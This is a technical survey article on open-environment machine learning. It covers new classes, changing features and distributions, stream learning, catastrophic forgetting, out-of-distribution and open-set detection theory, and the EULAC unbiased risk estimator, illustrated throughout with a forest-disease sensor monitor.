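# Open-environment machine learning: learning when classes, features, data distributions and objectives change

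## Closed and open environments in machine learning

Open-environment machine learning is the study of learning systems whose working conditions may change after training. Most machine learning assumes a closed environment, in which the classes to predict, the features that describe each case, the distribution that produces the data and the measure of success all stay as they were in training. In an open environment, at least one of these four may change, and nobody knows in advance how. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, named the field and divided it into these four kinds of change in *Open-environment machine learning* (2022). The article's recurring example is a monitor that diagnoses forest diseases from signals from sensors placed among the trees.

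### How a classifier learns

The monitor is a classifier trained by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that include the right answer. Each example pairs an instance $x$ with a label $y$. The instance is a list of measurements from one spot in the forest, such as temperature, humidity and the flow of sap in a tree. The label is the right answer, such as healthy, rust or root rot. Each measurement is a feature, the set of all possible lists is the feature space $\mathcal{X}$, and the set of permitted answers is the label set $\mathcal{Y}$. Training has to use $m$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ to produce a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ that also gives the right label for instances outside the training data.

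A loss function $L(\hat{y},y)$ puts a number on how bad it is to predict $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity that matters to the forest's owner is the risk, the expected loss over the instances that the monitor will meet. If $P$ is the distribution that generates instances together with their labels, the risk of $f$ is

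$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,].$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has $P$. Training uses the average loss on the examples instead:

$$\hat{f}=\arg\min_{f\in H}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $H$ is the family of functions under consideration, such as linear models or neural networks of a certain shape. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes it along with its usual repair: a flexible family contains functions that merely memorise the examples, so practitioners add a penalty for complexity.

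The average loss can stand in for the risk if the examples are drawn independently from the same $P$ as the test instances. *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting texts into categories, credits this assumption to Vapnik's 1995 work. Under this assumption, the average loss of any given function approaches its risk as $m$ grows. Without it, the average loss need not approach the risk, and Dietterich states that learning theory gives guarantees only when the training and test distributions are equal.

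### Where the four fixed factors enter

The monitor can only output labels in $\mathcal{Y}$. If an invasive pest brings a disease never before recorded in the region, the correct label lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$, so every label the classifier can output is wrong. Dietterich encountered this problem when a group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort photographs of freshwater insects into 54 taxonomic groups. The system did well on a separate test set, but real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. Training had divided the entire space of images among the 54 groups, so the system classified any picture of a twig as an insect. The group then tried having the system abstain when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20 percent of the familiar insects and accepted the same percentage of the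 novel objects.

The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ determines which measurements the monitor can use. A linear model, for instance, scores an instance by the sum $\sum_j w_j x_j$, with one learned weight $w_j$ per sensor. If a sensor's battery dies, its term in the sum has no value. If the foresters install a new sensor, the model has no weight for its measurements. Crude remedies are to guess the missing value and to ignore the new sensor, but ignoring it wastes information. Zhou points out that losing a feature differs from losing a class. A disease that disappears from the forest requires no action because the monitor will have no cases of it to report, whereas losing a feature can seriously harm the monitor's predictions.

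The distribution $P$ determines how much each error contributes to the risk. A monitor built on summer readings has a low average loss on summer readings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives each environment $e$ its own distribution $P_e$, so the same function has a different risk in each. A small $R_{\text{summer}}(f)$ puts no limit on $R_{\text{winter}}(f)$ unless something further connects the two seasons. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, would not count this example as drift, because they reserve the word for changes that nobody can foresee and treat the seasonal cycle as part of what the learner should model from the start. This objection is reasonable for a monitor with several years of records. For a monitor with records from only one summer, winter data is still new, although its designers know roughly when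 to expect it.

People specify the objective through the training loss and the measure they use to judge the finished model. Different measures can rank the same models differently. If 10 trees in 1,000 are diseased, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 99 percent, but its F1 score for disease, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of diseased trees found, is zero. In Zhou's example, the operators first dispatch many sensors to make the monitoring accurate. Once accuracy is high enough, they dispatch further sensors to keep the system running on as little power as possible. The original training loss has no term for power, so the trained model does not reflect the new aim. Unlike the other three kinds of change, this one can occur while the forest and its data stay the same, because it is a change in what the operators want.

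In *OEBench*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in 55 real streams of tabular data, including records of air quality, power use and sales. They cut each stream into consecutive windows. In 80 percent of the datasets, detectors found drift from one window to the next in more than a tenth of the windows. In 40 percent of the datasets, more than 5 percent of the items had missing values, and in 90 percent, more than 2 percent of the data were outliers. These figures suggest that stable data are the exception, but the datasets have no record of when drift really occurred, so the drift shares depend on the detectors. An outlier may also be a faulty measurement rather than a new class, and a missing value may be only a brief gap in a sensor's record. The study leaves out changes of objective, which Diao and colleagues judged much more complicated and left to future work.

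### Data that arrive as a stream

In the closed setting, training is finished before prediction begins. Sensors in a forest, however, send data continuously, so the dataset is never complete. Researchers call such data a stream. *Big Data Stream Mining*, a chapter from the book on the MOA software for stream learning, lists what an algorithm must do in this setting: look at instances one at a time and at most once, spend limited time on each, use limited memory, be ready to predict at any time, and adapt to changes over time. Most research simplifies this to a loop. An instance $x$ arrives, the current model predicts $\hat{y}=f(x)$, the true label $y$ arrives, and the pair $(x,y)$ updates $f$ before the next instance. Scoring each prediction before the update gives a running measure of accuracy without a separate test set.

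The loop makes learning easier than it is in practice, as MOA notes, because labels often come late or never. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment will not find out whether it was fraudulent, and in the forest somebody has to walk to the tree and examine it to get a label. Zhou therefore asks for more than the loop requires: the monitor should predict correctly for known diseases from the first day, report when it meets an unknown one, and learn the new disease from only a few instances, ideally without storing all the data it has received.

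Read and Žliobaitė dispute that last demand. They define a stream as only a way of getting access to data, which does not by itself force a learner to discard each instance after one look or to work within a tiny memory, and they complain that the field treats storage as a taboo. The field's benchmarks support their view. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) examined 16 popular stream datasets and found that only two had more than a million examples and more than half had fewer than 50,000, which most ordinary learning algorithms can process all at once. A stream learner therefore does need to answer at once and adapt quickly, but whether it can store data depends on the volume of data and on the machine. For example, a battery-powered device among the trees may well have to discard signals that a server might be able to store.

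The stream setting has since spread beyond sensor and tabular data. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) scores frontier AI systems on how well they use earlier experience as they work through a sequence of problems. Some variants change the environment partway through, so the systems have to adapt again.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

When engineers know what will change, they can simulate many examples of the change and train a large neural network on them. For example, sensor batteries fail, so they can blank out sensors at random during training to get a model that copes with missing readings. Zhou objects that in most practical tasks nobody knows what will change or how. Simulating the signals of a tree attacked by an unknown pest would require knowing what the pest does to the tree.

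Could a designer cover every possibility instead? Dietterich gives two reasons against it. The list of things that might matter has no end; the stock example in AI research is the car that will start only if, among countless other conditions, there is no potato in the tail pipe. And even if the list did end, learning theory says roughly that

$$\text{error rate}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}},$$

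so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data before it was good at anything.

The other remedy is to wait for the change and then train the model further on the new data. But a neural network trained further on new data only can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, according to *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017). It happens because further training lowers the average loss over only the new examples, so nothing stops the weights from moving to values that are useless for the old ones.

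Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, measured how much networks forget when they are trained on new classes. In one set of tasks, they trained networks on nine of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST collection and then on the tenth alone. A plain network trained on all ten digits together reached an accuracy of about 0.98. When trained in two steps, it ended at 0.10 over all ten digits in the worst of three such tasks, which is about what it would score by labelling every image as the new digit. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task, ended at 0.71, and at 0.31 when the second step introduced five new digits instead of one. Another method, which merges the weights of an old and a new network, reached 0.84 in the five-digit case. But it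 needed examples from the first task for tuning, and its calculations could take more than four hours and eight gigabytes of memory.

Storing all the data and retraining from scratch avoids forgetting, but the amount of computation depends heavily on how often the model is retrained. Retraining after each of $n$ readings means processing $1+2+\dots+n\approx n^2/2$ readings, or about 500 billion for a million readings, even with a single pass each time. Retraining after every 10,000 readings reduces the total to about 50 million. Zhou's objection that the burden is unbearable concerns frequent retraining, and it is correct in that case. A forest service that needs only monthly updates could keep all its data and retrain from scratch each month.

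Newer work has found a way between forgetting and storage, for one kind of model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on four tasks in turn, among them adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. They then had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the old tasks before each new one began, and trained on a combined loss,

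$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where the second term holds the model to its earlier behaviour on the generated examples and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The forgetting disappeared. It came back, in other experiments, when a model was so small for the amount of text behind it that it had no room left for new material.

This method depends on a model that can produce its own training data. A language model can do this, but a classifier that diagnoses disease from sensor readings cannot generate new readings. A second network could be trained to generate them, but Pfülb and Gepperth largely rule this out for devices in the field because each update requires more computation as the number of earlier tasks grows. Perfect memory is not always desirable either. Diao and colleagues found that stored examples and old models sometimes misled the learner after the distribution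 had changed. A learner in an open environment has to keep what still holds and discard what no longer does, but it cannot always distinguish the two using only the new data.

### The programme and its neighbours

Zhou calls the 2022 article "mostly a brief summary" of his and his colleagues' work, and many of the methods it presents do come from one circle of researchers. Its coverage is also uneven, because changing distributions have a long theoretical literature, while Zhou says changing objectives have "rarely been studied". Other researchers have still adopted its four-part division, including in *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for features that shift in tabular data, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), a test of a model for such data. Rival classifications of change also exist.

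Zhou concludes that open-environment learning is crucial for robust AI, meaning AI that performs excellently in the usual case and tolerably whatever else happens. Zhou cites Dietterich for this idea, from an earlier paper that began as a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich separates known unknowns, the uncertainties that a system's model represents, from unknown unknowns, the aspects of the world that the model leaves out, and argues that AI was not yet robust enough for cars, surgery or power grids. Open-environment learning addresses part of the problem of unknown unknowns. Dietterich's list of threats also includes cyberattacks and mistakes by human operators, which lie outside Zhou's four factors. Li and Cherukuri (2023), in *Embrace open-environment machine learning for robust AI*, a commentary in the same journal as Zhou's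 article, also link open-environment learning to robust AI and extend the link to artificial general intelligence, which is a much more ambitious claim.

"Open-world machine learning" usually means something narrower than open-environment machine learning. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, traces the phrase "open world" in AI to a 2008 address by Eric Horvitz. In machine learning it now refers mostly to unknown classes. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, define the setting as one where the test label set contains all the training labels and others, and divide the work into rejecting unknown instances, grouping them into new classes, and teaching those classes to the model. All of this falls under the first of the four factors, new classes. Zhou still counts an environment as closed if its designers know in advance which unseen class will appear. He also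 considers data from one different distribution, which some authors include under "open world", an easier problem than a distribution that keeps changing. A forest monitor could meet the full open-world definition by flagging the new disease and learning it within days, yet still be unable to cope with a dead battery.

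## Recognising instances of a class absent from training

Before a model that monitors forests can learn a new disease, it has to detect that some trees have a disease absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this, because it can only choose among the labels it already has. Researchers use two main remedies. One is to score how unusual each instance is and withhold the known labels when the score exceeds a threshold. The other is to collect unlabelled data after the new class has appeared and use them to infer where its instances lie in feature space.

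### Why ordinary classifiers mislabel new classes

A classifier for $K$ known classes computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each class, known as a logit, and outputs the class with the highest one. Neural networks usually convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for any other class. The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) points out that an instance of a new class therefore gets a known label, as the twigs in Dietterich's insect photographs did.

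A classifier can also assign the wrong label with high confidence. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes rust from root rot, and the gap between its two logits is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. A typical rusty tree has a gap of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 for rust. A tree attacked by an unknown pest, with readings five times those of the typical rusty tree, has a gap of 10. Its probability for rust is above 0.9999, although no rusty tree in the training data had similar readings.

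Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the failure to what training rewards. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured distances between those features reached an AUROC of 53.7. AUROC, the usual measure in this research, pairs each new-class instance with each known-class instance and gives the percentage of pairs in which the detector ranks the new-class instance as more unusual. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

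Li and colleagues also tested how well any detector could do with such features. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of known and new classes together, which is impossible in practice because the new classes are not available in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder collections of new images from the known classes. They count the remaining error as irreducible for every detector that uses the same features, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear detector might find a separation that a linear one misses.

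### How the task differs from its neighbours

Classifiers with a reject option abstain when they are unsure. Chow's classical rule abstains when the probability of error, $1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$, exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. The rule handles doubt between rust and root rot, but it assumes that the tree has one of the known diseases. When the tree has the unknown pest, such a classifier is confidently wrong and does not abstain. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) note in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* that it is easy to construct cases in which a new class causes this failure.

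Zero-shot learning assigns instances to classes that have no training examples, but it needs outside information, such as a description of each class. Zhou therefore regards these unseen classes as known. A forest service could use zero-shot learning to recognise a pest already damaging forests in a neighbouring country, but not one that nobody has described.

Open set recognition is closest to this task. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, define it as classifying the known classes accurately and dealing effectively with unseen ones. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, list the three errors such a system can make: accepting an instance of a new class as known, rejecting an instance of a known class, and confusing two known classes. Zhou also asks that the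 model learn the new class afterwards.

Much of the relevant research is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means finding inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) uses wildlife cameras to explain how this differs from open-set recognition. An infrared photograph taken at night looks very different from the daylight photographs used in training, but if the animal in it belongs to a known species, the system should accept it. Many OOD benchmarks take their unfamiliar inputs from new classes, though, so their results are also relevant to open-set recognition.

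### When detection is impossible

Zhou treats detection as a search for anomalies and notes that this approach fails when new-class instances look like outliers of the known classes. Suppose a new pest and a severe drought reduce sap flow to the same level. A tree with rust in a drought may have the same readings as a tree with the pest. Any rule that uses only the readings has to treat the two trees alike, so it will either miss the pest or raise a false alarm about the tree in a drought.

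In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if known and new data may overlap, no algorithm that trains on known classes alone can approach the best achievable risk in every environment, however much data it has. Two environments can have the same known classes but different new ones, and so require opposite decisions about the same instance. The training data are identical in both, so the algorithm cannot tell which environment it is in.

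*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection can be unlearnable even when known and new data do not overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its points, and a new class could lie in those gaps. Detection becomes learnable if known and new data are at least a distance $\tau$ apart, because the detector can accept only instances closer than $\tau$ to some training instance. This test rejects every new-class instance, and the share of known instances it wrongly rejects shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate. No amount of data fixed in advance is sure to be enough, unless the known data lie in a region of bounded size. Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that detection can be learnable without a minimum distance, for non-overlapping data in which the density of either the known or the new instances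 varies smoothly.

Zhou assumes that new-class instances are more abnormal than the outliers of known classes and, if they are not, suggests looking for another feature space in which they are. This may be difficult for insects. *CUBE* (2026), a study of insect recognition, notes that unknown species are often not visually anomalous, because they share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones. Fang and colleagues, however, found that detection is learnable for images when the new ones differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

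### Open space risk and scores with a threshold

One response is to penalise a classifier for giving known labels far from its training data. Liu and colleagues trace this approach to work by Walter Scheirer and colleagues in 2013. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) defines open space as the part of the feature space outside the support of the training samples. Let $f(x)=1$ if the model gives $x$ a known label and $f(x)=0$ otherwise, let $O$ be the open space, and let $S$ be the open space together with the region that the training data cover. The open space risk is

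$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx},$$

the fraction of the region with known labels that lies in open space. Suppose all healthy trees in the training data have a sap flow between 4 and 6 litres an hour, and the classifier labels every tree between 0 and 10 as healthy. The accepted range has length 10, and 8 of that is open space, so the risk is 0.8. Accepting only trees between 3 and 7 lowers it to 0.5.

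Shrinking the range further would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also reject healthy trees slightly outside the range seen in training. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) therefore balances open space risk against error on the training data. One weakness of open space risk is that it accounts for volume but not for where new classes tend to occur. A small accepted region near a known insect species may contain more new species than a huge region of feature values that no insect has.

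Most detectors compute a score $s(x)$ that rises as the instance $x$ becomes more unusual, and report a new class when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compared four common scores. In the table, $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal features, $\mu_c$ is their average in known class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within classes.

| Score | Formula | High when |
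|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $-\max_k p(k\mid x)$ | no known class has a high probability |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ | all the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$ | the features are far from every class average |
| Nearest neighbours | average distance from $\phi(x)$ to the nearest training features | few training instances are similar |

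The first two scores can disagree. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, because softmax depends only on differences. The energies are about −10.1 and −2.1, so only the energy score shows that the evidence for both classes is weak in the second case.

The threshold is usually set using only data from known classes. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) set it so that the system rejects 5 percent of known instances in a validation set. This controls the false alarm rate if later known instances resemble the validation set, but the share of new-class instances that the system detects remains uncontrolled because it depends on where those instances fall relative to the known classes.

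### Subtracting the known classes from unlabelled data

Unlabelled data can supply the missing information. If a new disease has already reached the forest, some of the recent readings come from trees that have it, although nobody has labelled them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, use such data in a method called EULAC ("augmented" is their word for new classes). Their starting point is the assumption that the test distribution is a mixture,

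$$P_{\text{test}}=\theta\,P_{\text{known}}+(1-\theta)\,P_{\text{new}},$$

where $\theta$ is the share of instances from known classes. The known classes have to look as they did in training and keep their relative frequencies, though a variant of the method relaxes the second requirement. Rearranging the densities gives

$$(1-\theta)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)=p_{\text{test}}(x)-\theta\,p_{\text{known}}(x).$$

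$p_{\text{test}}$ can be estimated from the unlabelled data and $p_{\text{known}}$ from the labelled data. Subtracting the known classes' contribution from $p_{\text{test}}$ then leaves the new class's contribution.

In an invented example, a region of the feature space holds 30 percent of the unlabelled readings and 10 percent of the known-class readings, and $\theta=0.6$. Known-class readings in this region then make up $0.6\times0.10=0.06$ of all unlabelled readings. The remaining $0.30-0.06=0.24$ belong to the new class, so 80 percent of the unlabelled readings in the region are new.

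A classifier does not need the density itself, only the risk. Let $L(f(x),y)$ be the loss, with "new" as an additional label. The risk on the test distribution is

$$R(f)=\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[L(f(x),y)]+(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L(f(x),\text{new})].$$

The second average runs over the new class, for which no labelled examples exist. The subtraction replaces it with two averages that the data can supply:

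$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[L(f(x),\text{new})]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L(f(x),\text{new})]-\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[L(f(x),\text{new})].$$

Inserting this into the risk gives

$$R(f)=\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[L(f(x),y)-L(f(x),\text{new})]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L(f(x),\text{new})].$$

The last term treats every unlabelled instance as new, and the first corrects for the known-class instances among them. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, proved this form for any loss. Zhang and colleagues had derived it for a one-versus-rest loss, which uses a separate function $f_k$ for each class and one, $f_{\text{new}}$, for the new class:

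$$L(f(x),y)=\psi(f_y(x))+\sum_{k\neq y}\psi(-f_k(x)),$$

where $\psi(z)$ is small when $z$ is large. With this loss, the difference inside the first average becomes

$$\psi(f_y)-\psi(-f_y)+\psi(-f_{\text{new}})-\psi(f_{\text{new}}).$$

The terms with a minus sign cause trouble. Even if $\psi$ is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, $-\psi$ curves the other way, and training could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing a loss for which $\psi(z)-\psi(-z)=-z$. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ qualifies. The difference then collapses to $f_{\text{new}}-f_y$, and the quantity to minimise over $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled instances is

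$$\frac{\theta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{new}}(x_i)-f_{y_i}(x_i)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\psi(f_{\text{new}}(x_j))+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\psi(-f_k(x_j))\Big).$$

For linear and kernel models, this estimate is convex. If $\theta$ is correct, it is also an unbiased estimate of the test risk under this loss, so practitioners can tune the method by ordinary cross-validation even though they have no labelled instances of the new class.

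All of this requires a value for $\theta$, which the data alone do not determine. In the invented example, the feature space outside the region holds 70 percent of the unlabelled readings and 90 percent of the known-class readings. The mass of the new class there is $0.70-0.90\,\theta$, which cannot be negative, so $\theta$ can be at most about 0.78. Every smaller value fits the figures equally well. At 0.78, the new class lies entirely inside the region and makes up 74 percent of its points. At 0.6, about 23 percent of the points outside the region are also new. At zero, every unlabelled reading is new.

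Methods for mixture proportion estimation, the problem of finding $\theta$, resolve this by taking the largest value that the data allow. That value is correct under a separability condition, which roughly requires some part of the feature space to contain known-class instances and no new ones. Under this condition, the estimator that Zhang and colleagues use converges to the true share at a rate of one over the square root of the smaller sample's size. If the new disease in the example also occurs outside the region and the true share is 0.6, the estimate will be too high, at 0.78.

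In tests on the MNIST digits, a wrong $\theta$ clearly reduced performance, but overestimating it did much less harm than underestimating it. When the separability condition fails, the estimate is biased upwards, which is the less harmful direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the kernel version of EULAC on nine datasets. In each, they hid a random half of the classes, repeated this ten times, and used 500 labelled, 1,000 unlabelled and 1,000 test instances. They measured macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes. EULAC had the best result on eight of the nine datasets against six other methods. Its margins varied widely. It scored 77.3 against the runner-up's 54.1 on a set of vehicle sensor data, but 86.2 against 85.1 on *segment*, where the difference was not significant. On the three datasets where they varied the amount of unlabelled data, performance rose with the amount.

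They also tested a deep-network version of EULAC on three image collections, with six classes known and four hidden. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, its AUROC was 85.2, against 69.9 for the best competitor. On MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, it was level with the best. The CIFAR-10 comparison is somewhat uneven, because EULAC trained on unlabelled images that included the hidden classes, while the competitors' figures came from an earlier study of methods designed to work without such images. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of unlabelled data than for EULAC's particular way of using them.

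Shu and colleagues' experiments show that the estimator can also do badly. On *Optdigits*, another set of digits, EULAC reached a macro-F1 of 69.0, compared with 91.5 in the original tests, which used the same numbers of instances. Shu and colleagues used linear models, which may explain the gap. On images of textures, EULAC scored 54.0, below the 70.9 of a plain one-versus-rest classifier that reports a new class when all its outputs are negative. Shu and colleagues' own version of the estimator scored 92.7. It allows any loss and adds a penalty to counter a known defect of such estimators. Because the formula subtracts one average from another, a flexible model can drive the estimated risk below zero, which is impossible for a real risk and a sign of overfitting.

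The approach also requires the unlabelled data to contain the new class, and a better loss would not change this. EULAC cannot detect a disease that first appears after the data were collected, which is why Zhou considers such methods not directly applicable to streams.

### A guarantee on the share of new instances caught

EULAC minimises the overall error, but a forest service may care more about how many infested trees it misses. Liu and colleagues, who include Dietterich, apply the same subtraction to this question. They need a clean training set with known classes only, an unlabelled set in which a share $\alpha=1-\theta$ of the instances is new, and an anomaly detector that gives each instance a score. Let $F_{\text{known}}(t)$, $F_{\text{mix}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the shares of known, unlabelled and new instances with a score of at most $t$. Then

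$$F_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t)-(1-\alpha)F_{\text{known}}(t)}{\alpha}.$$

To catch 95 percent of new instances, the algorithm picks the largest threshold at which the estimate of $F_{\text{new}}$ is at most $q=0.05$. A lower threshold would catch at least as many but raise more false alarms.

Dividing by $\alpha$ makes the estimate fragile. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, and at some threshold $F_{\text{known}}=0.90$ and $F_{\text{mix}}=0.82$. The formula gives $F_{\text{new}}=0.10$. If sampling noise moves $F_{\text{mix}}$ to 0.83, the result doubles to 0.20. The guarantee therefore requires a lot of data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm catches a share of at least $1-q-\epsilon$ of new instances if each of the two sets contains more than

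$$n=\frac{(2-\alpha)^2}{2\,\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

instances. For $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, this is about 7,900 when half of the unlabelled instances are new, 315,000 when a tenth are new, and 35 million when one in a hundred is. A new disease is rare at first, which is exactly when the formula demands the most data.

Liu and colleagues found with artificial data that the algorithm can work with far fewer instances than the theorem requires. With 10 percent new instances and sets of 10,000, it detected 97.5 percent of new instances, against a target of 98 percent. The theorem would have required about 860,000 instances to guarantee that result. With 1 percent new instances and sets of only 100, the algorithm detected 71 percent.

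The guarantee holds for any detector, and the detector's quality affects only the number of false alarms. A detector that gave known and new instances the same scores would still flag 95 percent of the new ones, but it would also flag 95 percent of the known ones. With Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector built from random trees, the algorithm wrongly flagged between 3.6 and 26.9 percent of known instances on six standard datasets, and more on images.

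In practice, nobody knows $\alpha$ exactly. An upper bound is enough for the guarantee, provided that the detector does not on balance give new instances lower scores than known ones. But overestimating $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point increased false alarms by 1 to 34 points, while the share of new instances caught rose by 1 to 5 points. This agrees with the MNIST result for EULAC, since assuming too many new instances is the same mistake as setting $\theta$ too low. The guarantee also requires all later new instances to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a survey of insects but unreasonable when an adversary chooses the inputs. In the forest example, a guarantee obtained for one invasive pest therefore does not cover the next.

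### Tests on pretrained models

Most recent detectors use features from a network pretrained on a huge dataset, often called a backbone. Researchers hope these features also capture differences that a network would not learn from the known classes alone. Bhatti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with six known and four new classes, freezing three backbones and training only a linear classifier on top. With CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts, the four scores reached an AUROC between 84 and 88. With ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet, they ranged from 48 to 65. CLIP's features did about as well without unlabelled data as EULAC had done with it, although the two studies hid different classes. CLIP's training data very probably included frogs and trucks, so these classes were new only to the linear classifier. Even the best score, with an AUROC of 87, rejected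 38 percent of known instances when it had to catch 95 percent of new ones.

Results in other fields depend heavily on how distinct the classes are. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) treats each animal as a class and reports AUROCs of 99.2 and 99.6 for two models. With an ideally chosen threshold that accepted one unknown animal in a thousand, the better model still identified 96 percent of the known ones. Huo and colleagues tested nine methods on wildlife photographs, using a frozen backbone trained on images of living things. Eight of the nine scored between 92 and 95 on African animals, but the same eight ranged from 75 to 98 on Swedish animals. PostMax, the best method on the African set, fell to 81 on the Swedish one.

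By contrast, detection works poorly on recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on common seizure types and tested seven scores for detecting unseen types. The best reached an AUROC of 66 on rare types the model had never trained on. When they held out one of the common types instead, all seven scored between 54 and 58. Even these low figures may overstate how well the scores detect new seizure types, because the rare types came from patients absent from training, so a detector could react to the unfamiliar patient rather than the seizure.

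The same model was only moderately good at telling the known seizure types apart, with an accuracy between 55 and 74 percent, whereas the cattle models were nearly perfect on known animals. Several earlier studies had linked higher accuracy on known classes to better detection of unknown ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this link on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76.19 percent, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08.

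A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so it is safest to conclude only that accuracy stops helping. Even the rise below 76 percent may partly have other causes, since most of the weaker models there had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network more robust to manipulated inputs and changes its logits. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the best recipes do not help because techniques such as blending training images raise accuracy but also compress the features, so that known and new classes overlap more. The effect differed between detectors, from a marked decline to none.

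The way a model gains accuracy therefore seems to affect how well it detects unfamiliar classes. When researchers progressively reduced the training data in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, accuracy and detection fell together, most clearly for unfamiliar images that resembled the known classes. *TS-OOD* (2025), a benchmark for time series such as sensor signals, reports a strong link between accuracy and detection for scores based on distance or density, and a weaker one for scores based on class probabilities. For a forest service, more training data is a safer choice than a training recipe that adds a point of accuracy, but the service would have to measure detection separately in either case.

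Vision-language models such as CLIP can also classify images without further training, by comparing them with a list of class names. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, points out that this list is limited, as fixed labels are. If the right name is missing, the model picks the closest wrong one. Somebody who knows the missing name can add it, which turns the task into zero-shot learning. Models also vary in how well they match images to the names they are given. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 560 concepts with more than 30,000 images. Later models were not consistently better than earlier ones, and those with a higher overall score did not improve in every category.

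## Adding new classes to a model while data keep arriving

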